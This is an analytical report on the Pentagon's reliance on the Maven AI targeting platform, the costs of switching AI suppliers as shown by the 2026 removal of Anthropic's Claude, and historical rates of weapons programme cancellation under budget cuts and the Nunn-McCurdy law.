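The strongest evidence that Maven lets a headquarters shrink comes from Emelia Probasco's study of the 18th Airborne Corps, which compares about 20 people using the system with the 2,000-strong targeting cell of 2003. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. Her subject was how the corps and its suppliers built the system, so she does not explain how anyone measured "performance" or whether the two cells handled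 similar targets.

The staffs of 2,000 and 20 belonged to two different organizations, so the figures don't show that one staff was cut. The smaller figure also leaves out much of the work that keeps the software running. At least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, helped build the system, and engineers updated it in 90-day cycles timed to the corps's exercises. When bad weather made a detection algorithm less accurate, soldiers could ask the developers to adjust it. Some of the labour had moved from the headquarters to contractors, so a fair comparison would count those people, and probably also the people who built the 2003 cell's software.

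Probasco also found that officers changed the unit's procedures at the same time as the software. This is good practice, but it means no one can isolate the software's own contribution. Switching Maven off would also leave the corps with procedures designed for software it no longer had.

Army leaders hoped Maven would help firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. If a cell of 20 did all of that work, with nobody checking anyone else's decisions, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Many dismissals would take less time, and several cells could share the load, but at that pace the smaller staff would have little time for second opinions.

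### Practice before rules in air defence

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied how decades of automation had already affected the people who operate air defences. They catalogued 28 systems used by at least 60 states, recording what each did automatically, how fast it reacted and how many targets it could track. They then examined incidents in which four such systems shot down airliners or friendly aircraft.

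Bode and Watts argue that each upgrade passed a little more of the work to the machine, until operators who had once controlled the weapon mostly supervised it. Several short-range systems react in about six seconds, which leaves almost no time to question a target. States kept buying, using and upgrading the systems without any government announcing that this much human control was enough. Bode and Watts say that this practice created an unspoken norm, a shared sense of what is appropriate, before diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014.

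After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army trusted the Patriot missile system's automatic mode so much that it reduced crews' training and experience. In two of their 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile aimed at its radar, and a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Since 1987 US law had required an "affirmative human decision" before such a system could fire, but nobody had defined the phrase. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, thought that in practice the Army could satisfy the requirement with a "warm body" at the console.

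The study makes a stronger case that human control declined than that a norm caused the decline. Bode and Watts infer the norm from public sources on what states did, and they acknowledge that they could not see the rules on when crews could fire. They also selected incidents that ended in disaster, which cannot show how often operators caught the machine's mistakes. A simpler explanation for much of the automation is that missiles arrive too quickly for people to handle, although that does not explain why the Army trained its crews less.

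Armed forces also changed some practices after failures. After the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot crews needed specific permission from an Air Force controller to fire, which Hawley says took the system "out of the fight". In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy then spent seven years on research and redesigned the ship's displays. The crew had believed the airliner was descending when their system correctly showed it climbing, so the problem was not excessive trust in the machine.

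Maven differs from Patriot in ways that weaken the comparison. A Patriot in automatic mode fires unless somebody stops it, whereas a Maven user selects a target, compares the available weapons and sends the strike for approval. Officers planning a strike usually have more than a minute, but they would lose much of that advantage if they had to make hundreds of decisions an hour.

Maven may be worse in another respect. The British and the US Navy soon knew they had lost aircraft, and their inquiries forced the Army to respond. If officers using Maven approve a wrong target on the ground, they may never find out, so the pressure to tighten the rules could be weaker.

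Of the lessons from Patriot, the one about training applies best to Maven. Confidence in automation led the Army to cut the experience that Patriot crews needed when the automation failed, and commanders who trust Maven could make the same cut. To find out whether they have, the Army would have to test how often users reject a wrong suggestion, and repeat the test as experienced users leave.

### What a force would have to rebuild

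Replacing Maven with a rival product would be very different from working without any such product. Basic retraining would take each user only about one working day if the new course were as short as the Army's. Rebuilding reports, applications and homemade tools such as Sergeant Brooks's would take more work. Much of the staff college's teaching might remain useful, since officers could still apply what they had learnt about planning with shared data.

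Returning to the older methods would mostly require more people. Even if Probasco's comparison overstates Maven's effect by a factor of ten, a 20-person cell that lost the software would need another 180 trained staff to keep the same pace. They would have to relearn tasks the software now does, such as matching weapons to targets and moving information between separate systems, and many of the officers who did this work in 2003 will have retired.

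The "six, eight, ten" older systems that Stanley says Maven has replaced are harder to assess. In March he described targeting staff working across "eight or nine", according to CSIS, but he did not list them or say whether the department had switched them off. A command could return to them at some cost if they still run on small budgets, but if technicians have dismantled them, it would have to rebuild them or buy something else.

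The change to situation reports would be easier to reverse. As long as the old Marine Corps order remains in force, a unit could go back to written reports within days, though headquarters would again have to combine them by hand. Going back gets harder once the new order is out and a generation of junior Marines has only ever filled in fields.

A force can check, before it has to, how well it still works without an AI system. The 18th Airborne Corps holds its Scarlet Dragon exercises three times a year, according to the U.S. Department of War. If it ran one day of them without Maven, some staff would keep practising the older methods and the Army would learn how many extra people the work now takes without the system, but soldiers would spend that day practising a slower way to fight.

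## Data, software and certification as barriers to switching

Even a headquarters that keeps all its older skills in practice could find it hard to change software. A new product has to read the old one's data, connect to the same sensors and networks, perform the tasks that users have automated, and be approved to run on classified computers. Nobody knows how long this takes for most military software, because few organizations have had to switch quickly. The Pentagon had to in 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff to stop using Claude, a language model (software that reads and writes text) made by the American company Anthropic.

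### The shared data model

Military data arrives in whatever form the maker of each sensor chose. A radar may report an object as a bearing and a distance, a drone may give a latitude and longitude, and an intelligence report may mention some trucks near a bridge. To put all three on one map, engineers need a shared data model that defines what counts as a vehicle, how to record where and when someone saw it, and who may look at the record. Palantir calls its version an "ontology".

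The shared data model saves a lot of work. If Central Command's analysts used eight separate tools, and each needed its own link to each of the 179 sources that fed Maven there in 2024, engineers would have to maintain 1,432 links. With the shared model they would need 187, one for each source and one for each tool. A ninth tool would take only one more link, but replacing the data model would mean redoing all 187 and running the old and new versions side by side until the last link works.

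If the supplier owns the data format, the buyer can export its records and still lose much of their value. A raw record might show a truck's location at 06:40 but not that an analyst had first marked the truck as a bus, or that a planner had since attached it to a proposed strike. That history is stored in the links between records, and a rival's software may have no way to store those links.

### Prompts, permissions and rights

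Language models create a dependence that older software did not. Users learn by trial and error how to word prompts, which are written requests in ordinary language. Some then build workflows, in which the output of one step becomes the input of the next. Suppose the first step produces a table of vehicle sightings with the time in the third column. If a new model puts the time in the second column, the next step may stop or carry on with the wrong numbers. Someone therefore has to retest every workflow, including those that seem to run normally.

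Switching models was a problem for Palantir as well as its customers. Maven contained prompts and workflows that Palantir's engineers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. One source said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software as well as choose another model.

Experienced users also know where a model tends to go wrong. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, studies how people come to trust machines too much. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, she said she expected that risk to rise slightly just after a change, because staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its successor made different ones.

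Before software can run on a secret network, security officials examine how it stores data, who can access it and whether an attacker could use it to get in. Approval generally covers one version in one setting, so a replacement needs its own. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months". The first supplier approved therefore has no competitors for a while. Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced in November 2024 that they would offer Claude in a setting approved for secret information, and more than a year later no other company's language model was publicly known to be running on the classified networks.

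The last barrier is legal, because a government that pays for software does not automatically gain the right to take it to another supplier. Under US rules, its data rights depend largely on who paid for development and what the contract says, and for a commercial product it usually gets an ordinary customer's licence. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) points out that Maven was partly a public investment, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military. The Pentagon can look for another platform, but it cannot simply give Maven's code to a second firm to maintain.

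### The F-35's maintenance records

The F-35 fighter has had most of these problems for longer. Lockheed Martin supplied it with the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which schedules maintenance, orders parts and holds each aircraft's records. Many parts have an electronic record, and if that record is missing or wrong, ALIS may list the aircraft as unfit to fly even when a mechanic can see that the part is sound.

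In 2020 the Government Accountability Office reported that this happened often enough that units tracked parts by other means. One Air Force unit estimated that it spent more than 45,000 hours a year on extra tasks and manual workarounds, roughly the working time of 22 people.

When the Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to build the F-35, it left the company in charge of supporting the aircraft and did not secure much of the technical data that a competitor would need. As a result, it could not easily switch to another support contractor. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, called the arrangement a serious mistake that had given the contractor a lasting monopoly. The government can try to buy the data later, but by then the company knows that the government has no alternative supplier.

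In January 2020 the Pentagon announced a successor to ALIS called ODIN. The Pentagon planned to finish the change by the end of 2022 but missed that date. The first new equipment it sent to squadrons ran the old ALIS software, and Lockheed Martin kept much of the work. A cut in the development budget also slowed the project, so data rights were not the only cause of the delay.

Even so, this is better evidence of lock-in than a long-lived programme usually provides, because the buyer had judged its own system inadequate by its own measures and chosen a replacement, but still could not switch on schedule. It is harder to say how much the data problem reduced readiness. In 2023 the auditors found that only about 55 per cent of F-35s could fly their missions, far below the services' goals. They listed missing technical data, shortages of spare parts and slow repair depots among the causes, but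 did not estimate how much each contributed.

### The order to remove Claude

In February 2026 Claude was used in many places for a fairly narrow job: reading large numbers of intelligence reports and summarizing what they had in common. Kahn described it as sitting on top of existing software, more like a chatbot than an independent agent, with no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that a defence official had already conceded that replacing it quickly would be difficult because rival companies were "just behind" in specialized government uses.

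On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would stop using the company's products within six months. A memo dated 6 March from Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove them. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, the order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and also applied to contractors' defence work. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical work with no viable alternative. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that she reserved them for "rare and extraordinary circumstances".

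The deadline then moved twice, from 27 August under Hegseth's six-month limit to 2 September under Davies's 180-day limit, and then to 29 September. The second change came on 2 April, when Davies issued an almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The new memo no longer described Anthropic as an unacceptable risk to the supply chain.

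Passing the order down took up much of the 180 days. The Air Force issued its own version on 21 May, seven weeks after the April memo, and its research laboratory formally notified contractors on 9 July. By then 98 days had passed, although some contractors had heard earlier. The laboratory told them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Even reporting was difficult, because software firms build on one another's products and a customer may not know that an application uses Claude in the background.

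Some organizations acted quickly. Ten defence start-ups backed by one investment firm, J2 Ventures, stopped using Claude for defence work and began replacing it within days, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. On 20 March, Colonel Arlon Smith, the officer in charge of the Marine Corps' Project Dynamis, said the Corps would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. The start-ups risked losing contracts, and the Marines still had few Maven accounts compared with today.

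People who relied on Claude every day were much slower to switch. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. One IT contractor said career staff hated the order because they had finally persuaded operators to use AI. Others expected the dispute to end and wanted to be able to go back to Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping for a settlement before the deadline.

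The reluctance to switch also had a practical reason. Rebuilding a workflow for another model might be wasted effort if the order was withdrawn, and keeping the old one available was a hedge, much as the Pentagon's four B-1 prototypes had been after 1977. Anthropic was challenging the ban in court, and the prospect of a reversal weakened only in late September, when an appeals court upheld the ban (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

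The change disrupted work in the meantime. One official said staff had gone back to Microsoft Excel for some of the searches through large datasets that Claude had done. Developers lost Claude Code, which they had used widely, and the agents they had set up to sift data. A senior official sympathized but thought they should not have relied on a single tool. Nobody has published the total money or working hours the change took.

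### How long it took

Early estimates suggested that replacing Anthropic's products would be slow. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off those in use in the Iran war, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

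In early March the Pentagon began testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI with 25 of its heaviest users to see which they preferred (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic, and that the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 5 October an official announced that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether.

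That was 220 days after Hegseth's announcement, 39 days past his original deadline and six days past the revised one.

Saunders's estimate therefore looks too long for this case. He may have been thinking of replacing a whole system, whereas the Pentagon was changing one component inside systems that already had approval. Officials may also have shortened the reviews because the order came from the top. If the reviews were shorter because less had changed, the time saved was real, but if officials skipped checks, the switch may cause faults or security problems later.

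Claude's use in Maven is also disputed. Former defence officials and contractors told the BBC that staff used Claude until late September for research, intelligence work and operations against Iran. Citing the BBC, Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) states that Claude was still in Maven more than a month after Hegseth's August deadline. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), also citing the BBC, says Claude's use ended in early October. It quotes a former official as saying that such tools are not plug-and-play and that removing them is painful.

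Michael and the BBC's sources agree that some classified work still ran on Claude in September, and Michael put the remainder at a tenth. Their accounts of Maven conflict unless most of its users had changed models by the summer while a few workflows, or one command, still depended on Claude. Michael, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, had reason to present its removal as easy, as did Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that Sankar said Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact. Most of the BBC's sources were anonymous, and those who had left the department may not have known which model a given command was using in September.

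Michael also did not say what he was counting. Ninety per cent of users could have moved while the most complicated workflows, which would take longest to rebuild, had not.

### The model changed and the platform stayed

Pentagon staff distributed Davies's removal order to senior leaders on 9 March, the day of Feinberg's memo on making Maven permanent. Over the next seven months, the system's two layers went in opposite directions.

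| | Model layer (Claude) | Platform layer (Maven) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | The only company's language model on classified networks | About 50,000 users |
| Order in March | Remove within 180 days | Make permanent by the end of September |
| Rivals ready to take over | OpenAI, Google and xAI | None that the Pentagon had publicly tested |
| By early October | Replaced by several models | More than 100,000 users, and open to every Marine command |

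Palantir's platform probably made the model easier to replace, because Maven's users kept the same map, data and approval steps, and Palantir's engineers did much of the rebuilding. A person close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the models was simple, and the magazine put the time at minutes. The work on everything attached to the models took months. But the arrangement also left the Pentagon relying on Palantir to manage the change, and the new prompts and workflows now sit inside Palantir's platform, as the old ones did.

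On 31 August officials added ChatGPT and Grok to Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified portal for commercial models (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Less than two weeks later one official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the models less than the portal, which could not connect to other software, run agents or work inside an email inbox. Adding models therefore did little for this official, whose main problem was the platform. The comparison is one person's estimate, though, and probably reflects the tasks that suit AI best.

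The Claude case provides little evidence of how long it would take to replace Maven, because nobody tried to. Replacing it now would mean moving twice as many people as in January, along with more of their work.

The circumstances were also unusually favourable to a quick change of model. Claude had been on the classified networks for little more than a year, and OpenAI announced a deal to take over classified work within hours of the ban. The order came from the defence secretary, and one official told Reuters that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". A test showing that a rival was slightly better would not have had the same effect. If the Pentagon starts using models as agents that carry out long series of tasks on their own, the next replacement could take longer, because more of the work would depend on how a particular model behaves.

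Outsiders also cannot tell whether the new models are better for the work. Michael said that people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's Claude and found Grok much faster than either. In March, an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The comparison Michael reported was between newly installed models and one the department was trying to remove, which is the mistake that Earle Strong's typing experiment was designed to avoid. In late October, Toh and Mullins still thought it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, though the reports they cite on the difficulty of removing Claude date from March.

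The Pentagon switched because of a dispute over who sets the rules for using a model, so it would have switched even if every rival had been worse. Under the replacement rule, the case therefore gives a rough estimate of *S(t)*, at least in time, but almost no information about *g*. Michael's own lesson did not depend on the dispute. He said relying on a single model had been a mistake because whichever one the department chose might fall behind.

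### Clouds and control layers

The military can also become dependent on the computing infrastructure beneath a model. Toh and Mullins argue that it has in some cases become so reliant on one vendor that it has little freedom to choose a better or more secure platform. Their example is the US Navy, which, according to a September 2025 report, had built a custom cloud system on Microsoft's Azure service and could not move it elsewhere without rebuilding it. Cloud companies offer their own databases, security controls and monitoring tools, and software that uses them will not run unchanged on a competitor's machines. A customer can avoid this by using only features that every provider offers, but must then do more of the work itself.

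Wei and Shu (2026) offer an engineering response to the Claude dispute in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. They worry less about the cost of replacing a supplier than about what the supplier can do before it is replaced. It can refuse certain uses, change the model's behavior through updates, or threaten to withdraw the model. It may also be the only party able to find out why the model rejected a request. Users can gradually come to regard whatever the model will do as normal.

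They propose putting commercial models behind a control layer that the state owns. This software would receive each request, choose a model and send it the task. The model would return its answer in a standard form, so that later steps would not depend on one company's output format or read the wrong numbers when a column moved. The control layer would then apply the state's own rules, pass the result to a person with the authority to approve it, and record which model and version had produced it. If a supplier withdrew, the system would send the work to another model or continue with reduced functions.

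Wei and Shu argue for this design but did not build or test the system. They suggest that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. In February 2026, a mission that relied on Claude could have continued only after a delay of several months, which would be of little use during a war.

As the Anthropic dispute shows, a control layer can block an answer that the state does not want, but it cannot make a model give an answer that its developer has trained it to refuse. For that, the state needs a different model or one it has trained itself.

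The control layer would also do much of what Maven does now, such as connecting models to data and users, routing their work and recording what happens. If Palantir supplied it, the Pentagon would be protected against Anthropic but still depend on Palantir. If the Pentagon wrote its own, it would have to rebuild Maven's links to its data sources, certify the new system for secret networks and move more than 100,000 people onto it.

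## How often weapons programmes are stopped

Replacing Maven would be slow and expensive, but governments have often stopped programmes that were expensive to leave. By 2016 the services, the Pentagon's leaders, the White House or Congress had cancelled 58 (19 per cent) of the 312 major American weapons programmes that entered full development between fiscal 1965 and 2009. These figures come from *Influences on the Timing and Frequency of Cancellations and Truncations* (McNicol, 2017), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon.

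Full development begins at a decision called Milestone B, when officials approve a cost estimate and, in most cases, the number of units to buy. McNicol counted a programme as cancelled if it never produced a complete unit, or produced units only for testing and development. He made judgement calls on about ten programmes that did not fit neatly.

| Managed by | Entered full development | Cancelled | Rate |
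|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 77 | 18 | 23% |
| Navy | 110 | 15 | 14% |
| Air Force | 79 | 13 | 16% |
| Several services jointly | 46 | 12 | 26% |

The average cancellation rate for programmes run by a single service was about 17 per cent. Joint programmes had the highest rate, even though they should be safer if a large constituency protects a programme, because more than one service wants them. Perhaps services that share a programme also disagree about what it should do. But the numbers are small, and differences this large would appear by chance about 18 per cent of the time even if all four true rates were equal.

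The services, which are usually a weapon's strongest defenders, started 21 of the 58 cancellations. The defence secretary's office started 23, Congress ten and the White House four. McNicol credited the secretary's office whenever he found no evidence for anyone else, so its share may be too high. Some of the services' decisions may not have been voluntary, because a service that expects the secretary or Congress to end a programme may end it first to keep some say over where the money goes.

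Half of the cancellations came within 4.8 years of Milestone B, though one came after more than 19 years. Most of this early clustering follows from McNicol's definition of cancellation rather than from rising switching costs. The definition excludes any programme that has delivered working units to the troops, even if it is stopped later.

For programmes that got that far, McNicol compared the number of units bought with the number planned. Among 162 finished programmes, the median purchase was 100 per cent of the plan and the average was 118 per cent. In 24 programmes, it was less than half. The Air Force bought 29 per cent of the F-22 fighters it had planned, and the Navy bought 18 per cent of its planned F-14Ds. McNicol saw no clear line between cuts of this size and cancellation. If those 24 are added to the 58, officials stopped or more than halved at least 82 of the 312 programmes,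 or 26 per cent.

### Budgets and cost overruns

McNicol's best predictor of cancellation was a falling budget. Adjusted for inflation, Pentagon spending on new equipment fell about 65 per cent between 1985 and 1994 and about 45 per cent between 2008 and 2013. Officials cancelled 32 programmes in the 14 years those periods cover, or 2.3 a year. In the other 38 years they cancelled 26, or about 0.7 a year.

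To check whether this could be luck, he used a simple model in which every programme has the same small chance of cancellation each year. Under this model, the probability of 21 or more cancellations in the first period is 0.3 per cent, and the probability of 11 or more in the second is 4 per cent. The contrast is probably a little exaggerated, because his database starts with programmes that entered development in 1965 and so contains few that could have been cancelled in the late 1960s.

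Equipment spending nearly halved between 1969 and 1975, but cancellations did not cluster. McNicol attributes this to much of the Vietnam-era money having gone on munitions and on replacing lost aircraft, so that cutting it put less pressure on new programmes. That is plausible, but the pattern of cancellations clustering when spending falls sharply then holds in only two of the three large declines.

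Cost overruns were a weak predictor of cancellation. Of 156 completed programmes, 43 had overrun their original cost per unit by at least 50 per cent, and nine of those had at least doubled it. McNicol could estimate cost growth for only 25 of the cancelled programmes, and ten of those had overrun by at least 50 per cent. The cancelled programmes did somewhat worse as a group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their true overruns were probably larger than estimated, because the last available report often predates the bad news that led to the cancellation.

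In *Failure is not an Option*, Bogan, Kellermann and Percy (2017) examined eight cancelled programmes and attributed the cancellations to slow technical progress, harmful involvement by Congress, skipped early reviews and big changes in requirements. These may well be causes, but the study has no comparison group of programmes that survived, and many of those may have had the same problems.

Cancellations also depended on who was in charge and what threats they faced. Robert Gates, defence secretary from 2006 to 2011, made at least four of the seven cancellations that official reports clearly attribute to a defence secretary. Of the 27 programmes that entered full development between 1987 and 1989, officials cancelled 11, mostly in the four years after the Berlin Wall fell. Those 11 included a smaller intercontinental missile and a plan to carry Peacekeeper missiles on trains, both designed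 for the Cold War, which was ending.

A programme's performance only partly decides its fate. McNicol thought the root cause of many cancellations was a mismatch between the Pentagon's aims and its budget. Maven is under little pressure of this kind, since officials asked for more than eight times as much money for its parent programme in fiscal 2027 as in 2026.

### A law that presumes termination

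In 1982, after the costs of the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile system rose sharply, Congress passed a law requiring cost overruns to be reported publicly. Senator Sam Nunn and Representative David McCurdy, after whom the law is named, hoped this would force officials to ask whether a programme was still worth its price. Senator John Tower, who initially opposed the idea, compared it to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks".

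The law tracks the average cost of each unit, both with and without development and construction costs. If either figure grows too much, the programme is in "breach":

| Growth in cost per unit, compared with | Significant breach | Critical breach |
|---|---|---|
| The latest approved estimate | 15% | 25% |
| The original estimate | 30% | 50% |

Congress added the test in the second row in 2006 because the Pentagon had been able to avoid breaches by approving a new estimate. The change put 11 more programmes in breach, according to *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (Schwartz and O'Connor, 2016), a report for the Congressional Research Service.

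After a significant breach the Pentagon only has to notify Congress. After a critical one it must find the cause of the overrun, estimate the cost of alternatives and identify which other programmes would lose money. Since 2009 the law has required the defence secretary to end the programme unless he certifies in writing that:

- it is essential to national security;
- nothing cheaper would provide an acceptable capability that meets the military requirement;
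- the new cost estimate is reasonable;
- it matters more than the programmes that will pay for it;
- its managers can control further costs.

If he certifies it, officials must restructure the programme, withdraw its last milestone approval and grant a new one. The process can take more than six months.

The secretary usually certifies programmes that breach the cost limits. The Government Accountability Office counted 74 breaches in 47 programmes between 1997 and 2009 (*Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, 2011). Two of the 47 failed to win certification: a Navy missile defence system and the Army's Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter. The Pentagon also ended five others, but the auditors could not tell whether the breach was the reason. So at most seven of the 47, or 15 per cent, ended because of a breach.

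Later figures are similar. Schwartz and O'Connor list 24 critical breaches between 2007 and 2015 and name three programmes that were terminated after a breach, or one for every eight breaches. The three were the same Army helicopter, a new presidential helicopter and a family of vehicle radios. POGO counts four terminations, which matches their list only if POGO includes the Navy system cancelled in 2001.

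Even so, these numbers may understate the law's effect. The Marines' Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle and the NPOESS weather satellite are both on the list of breaches and among the eight cancelled programmes that Bogan and colleagues studied. Nobody can say how much the bad publicity contributed to their cancellation. Programmes are also hard to end by the time a breach triggers the law, since 20 of the 37 breaches in those nine years came during production.

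Cost thresholds can mislead because the average cost of a weapon depends partly on how many are ordered. The Air Force once cut its order for a small guided bomb from 24,000 to 12,600 because it expected to need fewer. Each bomb became slightly cheaper to make, but the development cost was spread over about half as many, so the average cost rose by 17 per cent and crossed the threshold for a significant breach. Managers can also change an order to stay below a threshold. The manager of a Marine attack helicopter programme reportedly said the programme had cut a planned purchase from 105 aircraft to 58 to avoid a critical breach.

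### The Sentinel missile

The largest recent test of the law is Sentinel, the missile that Northrop Grumman is building to replace Minuteman III. The Pentagon approved full development in September 2020, at an expected cost of about $77.7 billion. By January 2024 the forecast had risen to about $160 billion, and the Air Force declared a critical breach. *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (Losey, 2026) attributes the breach mainly to the cost of building a large network of silos and launch centres across the Great Plains.

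In July 2024 the Pentagon certified a modified version of the Sentinel missile programme at about $140.9 billion, 81 per cent above the original estimate. A critical breach begins at 50 per cent above that estimate, or about $116.6 billion if the number of missiles stayed the same. The review cut the forecast by about $19 billion but left it about $24 billion above that limit. The Pentagon also withdrew the programme's 2020 development approval.

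The second condition on the secretary's list, that nothing cheaper would meet the military requirement, explains much of the result. The requirement was to keep a large force of land-based missiles, so a smaller, cheaper force would not have counted as an alternative. Under the law, the secretary therefore judges whether a programme is the best way to meet a requirement that others set.

The obvious alternative to Sentinel was to keep Minuteman III for longer. Sentinel's delays may now force the Air Force to do that anyway, keeping the old missile in service through 2050, 14 years longer than planned, according to a GAO study reported by Defense One (2026). The Pentagon may still have been right to certify Sentinel, since an old missile may become unreliable, but for now the country still relies on Minuteman III.

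The design also changed substantially after the Pentagon certified its cost estimate. The Air Force had meant to reuse the Minuteman silos, but in spring 2025 it decided that building new ones would cost less than repairing the existing silos, which are more than fifty years old. It now plans 450 new silos, up to 120 of which could be on land it would have to buy, according to Hadley (2026), in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*. In September 2026, more than two years after the certification, Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that new cost figures were still not ready.

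Software is another source of delay. Military Times (2026) reported that auditors saw it as a major risk, and that the first flight had slipped by about four years, to March 2028. The Air Force expects the missile to enter service in the early 2030s instead of 2029.

On 5 December 2026 Sentinel was close to regaining its approval (Wolfe, 2026, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*). A few days earlier the Air Force had given the engineering firm Amentum an order worth up to $5.24 billion to support all its intercontinental missile programmes (Singsit, 2026, *Amentum wins up to $5.24bn US Air Force ICBM support contract*). Some of that work would be needed even if Sentinel ended, because the old missiles also need engineers. The law has made the Air Force redesign Sentinel and justify it again, but the programme has continued through nearly three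 years of review.

### What the counts leave out

McNicol's 19 per cent leaves out programmes stopped before Milestone B, when stopping is easiest. He lists 12 further cancelled programmes that either never reached Milestone B or were not in the largest category, but he includes only those that had filed a formal report to Congress. Nobody has counted the ideas that officials dropped earlier, and including them would raise the share of programmes stopped, perhaps by a lot. The breach figures are also incomplete, because Missile Defense Agency programmes did not report breaches at the time of the 2011 audit and the law exempts highly sensitive classified programmes.

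Cancellation also often comes after heavy spending. *Why the Pentagon Spent $46B on 12 Weapon Programs it Never Finished*, a news article on an analysis by the think tank CSBA, reports that the Pentagon spent $46 billion between 2001 and 2011 on at least a dozen programmes that never became operational. More than half went on three Army programmes: the Crusader howitzer (over $2 billion), the Comanche scout helicopter ($8 billion) and Future Combat Systems, a planned family of vehicles and other equipment (more than $16 billion). The officials who cancelled Future Combat Systems were evidently able to ignore sunk costs in the end, but they could have saved most of the money by deciding earlier. A count that records only whether a programme ended does not distinguish early cancellations from late ones.

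A cancelled programme may also have a successor that serves the same constituency. After ending Comanche in 2004, the Army started the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter to do a similar job, then cancelled it in 2008. Army Secretary Pete Geren promised an alternative that would "meet this critical capability for our soldiers". Both programmes count as cancellations in the statistics, but Army aviators kept asking for a scout helicopter throughout. The Nunn-McCurdy law encourages such successors by requiring a secretary who ends a programme to tell Congress how the Pentagon will meet the need it was supposed to fill.

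Ending a programme may not limit a capability. After the Cold War, the United States cancelled the small missile and the missile trains but kept hundreds of Minuteman IIIs, which it is now spending $141 billion to replace. A government can also give up a capability without ending a programme, as the Air Force did when it removed the extra warheads from Minuteman III, a capability that had worried arms controllers for forty years. Even exact cancellation rates would therefore be little help in judging whether governments can restrain military AI.

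### Whether software would appear at all

The data include some programmes that depend heavily on software, because the Pentagon bought them as if they were hardware. The cancelled vehicle radios are one example, and GAO attributes five of its 74 breaches to command, communications and intelligence systems. Software bought in the newer ways is much less likely to appear in the data.

The Nunn-McCurdy law covers only the largest programmes, defined as those spending more than about $3 billion on procurement or $525 million on research in 2020 dollars. It does not cover the "middle tier" route for faster purchases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). It also leaves out the cost of operating and supporting a weapon, which analysts put at two-thirds or more of its lifetime cost. A software licence that an office renews every year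 looks more like an operating cost than a purchase. In 2008 senators proposed a similar law for information technology, with thresholds of 20 and 40 per cent, but it did not pass.

Maven may be big enough to qualify, since the Pentagon plans to ask for at least $9.6 billion over five years for the programme that pays for it. But the law applies to cost per unit, and software has no obvious unit. If the unit were a user, the programme would have cost roughly $5,000 per user in fiscal 2025 and 2026. The fiscal 2027 request, at more than $2 billion for 100,000 users, comes to about $20,000 per user. That 300 per cent increase would be several times the threshold for a critical breach, although some of the money pays for cloud computing and other firms' products.

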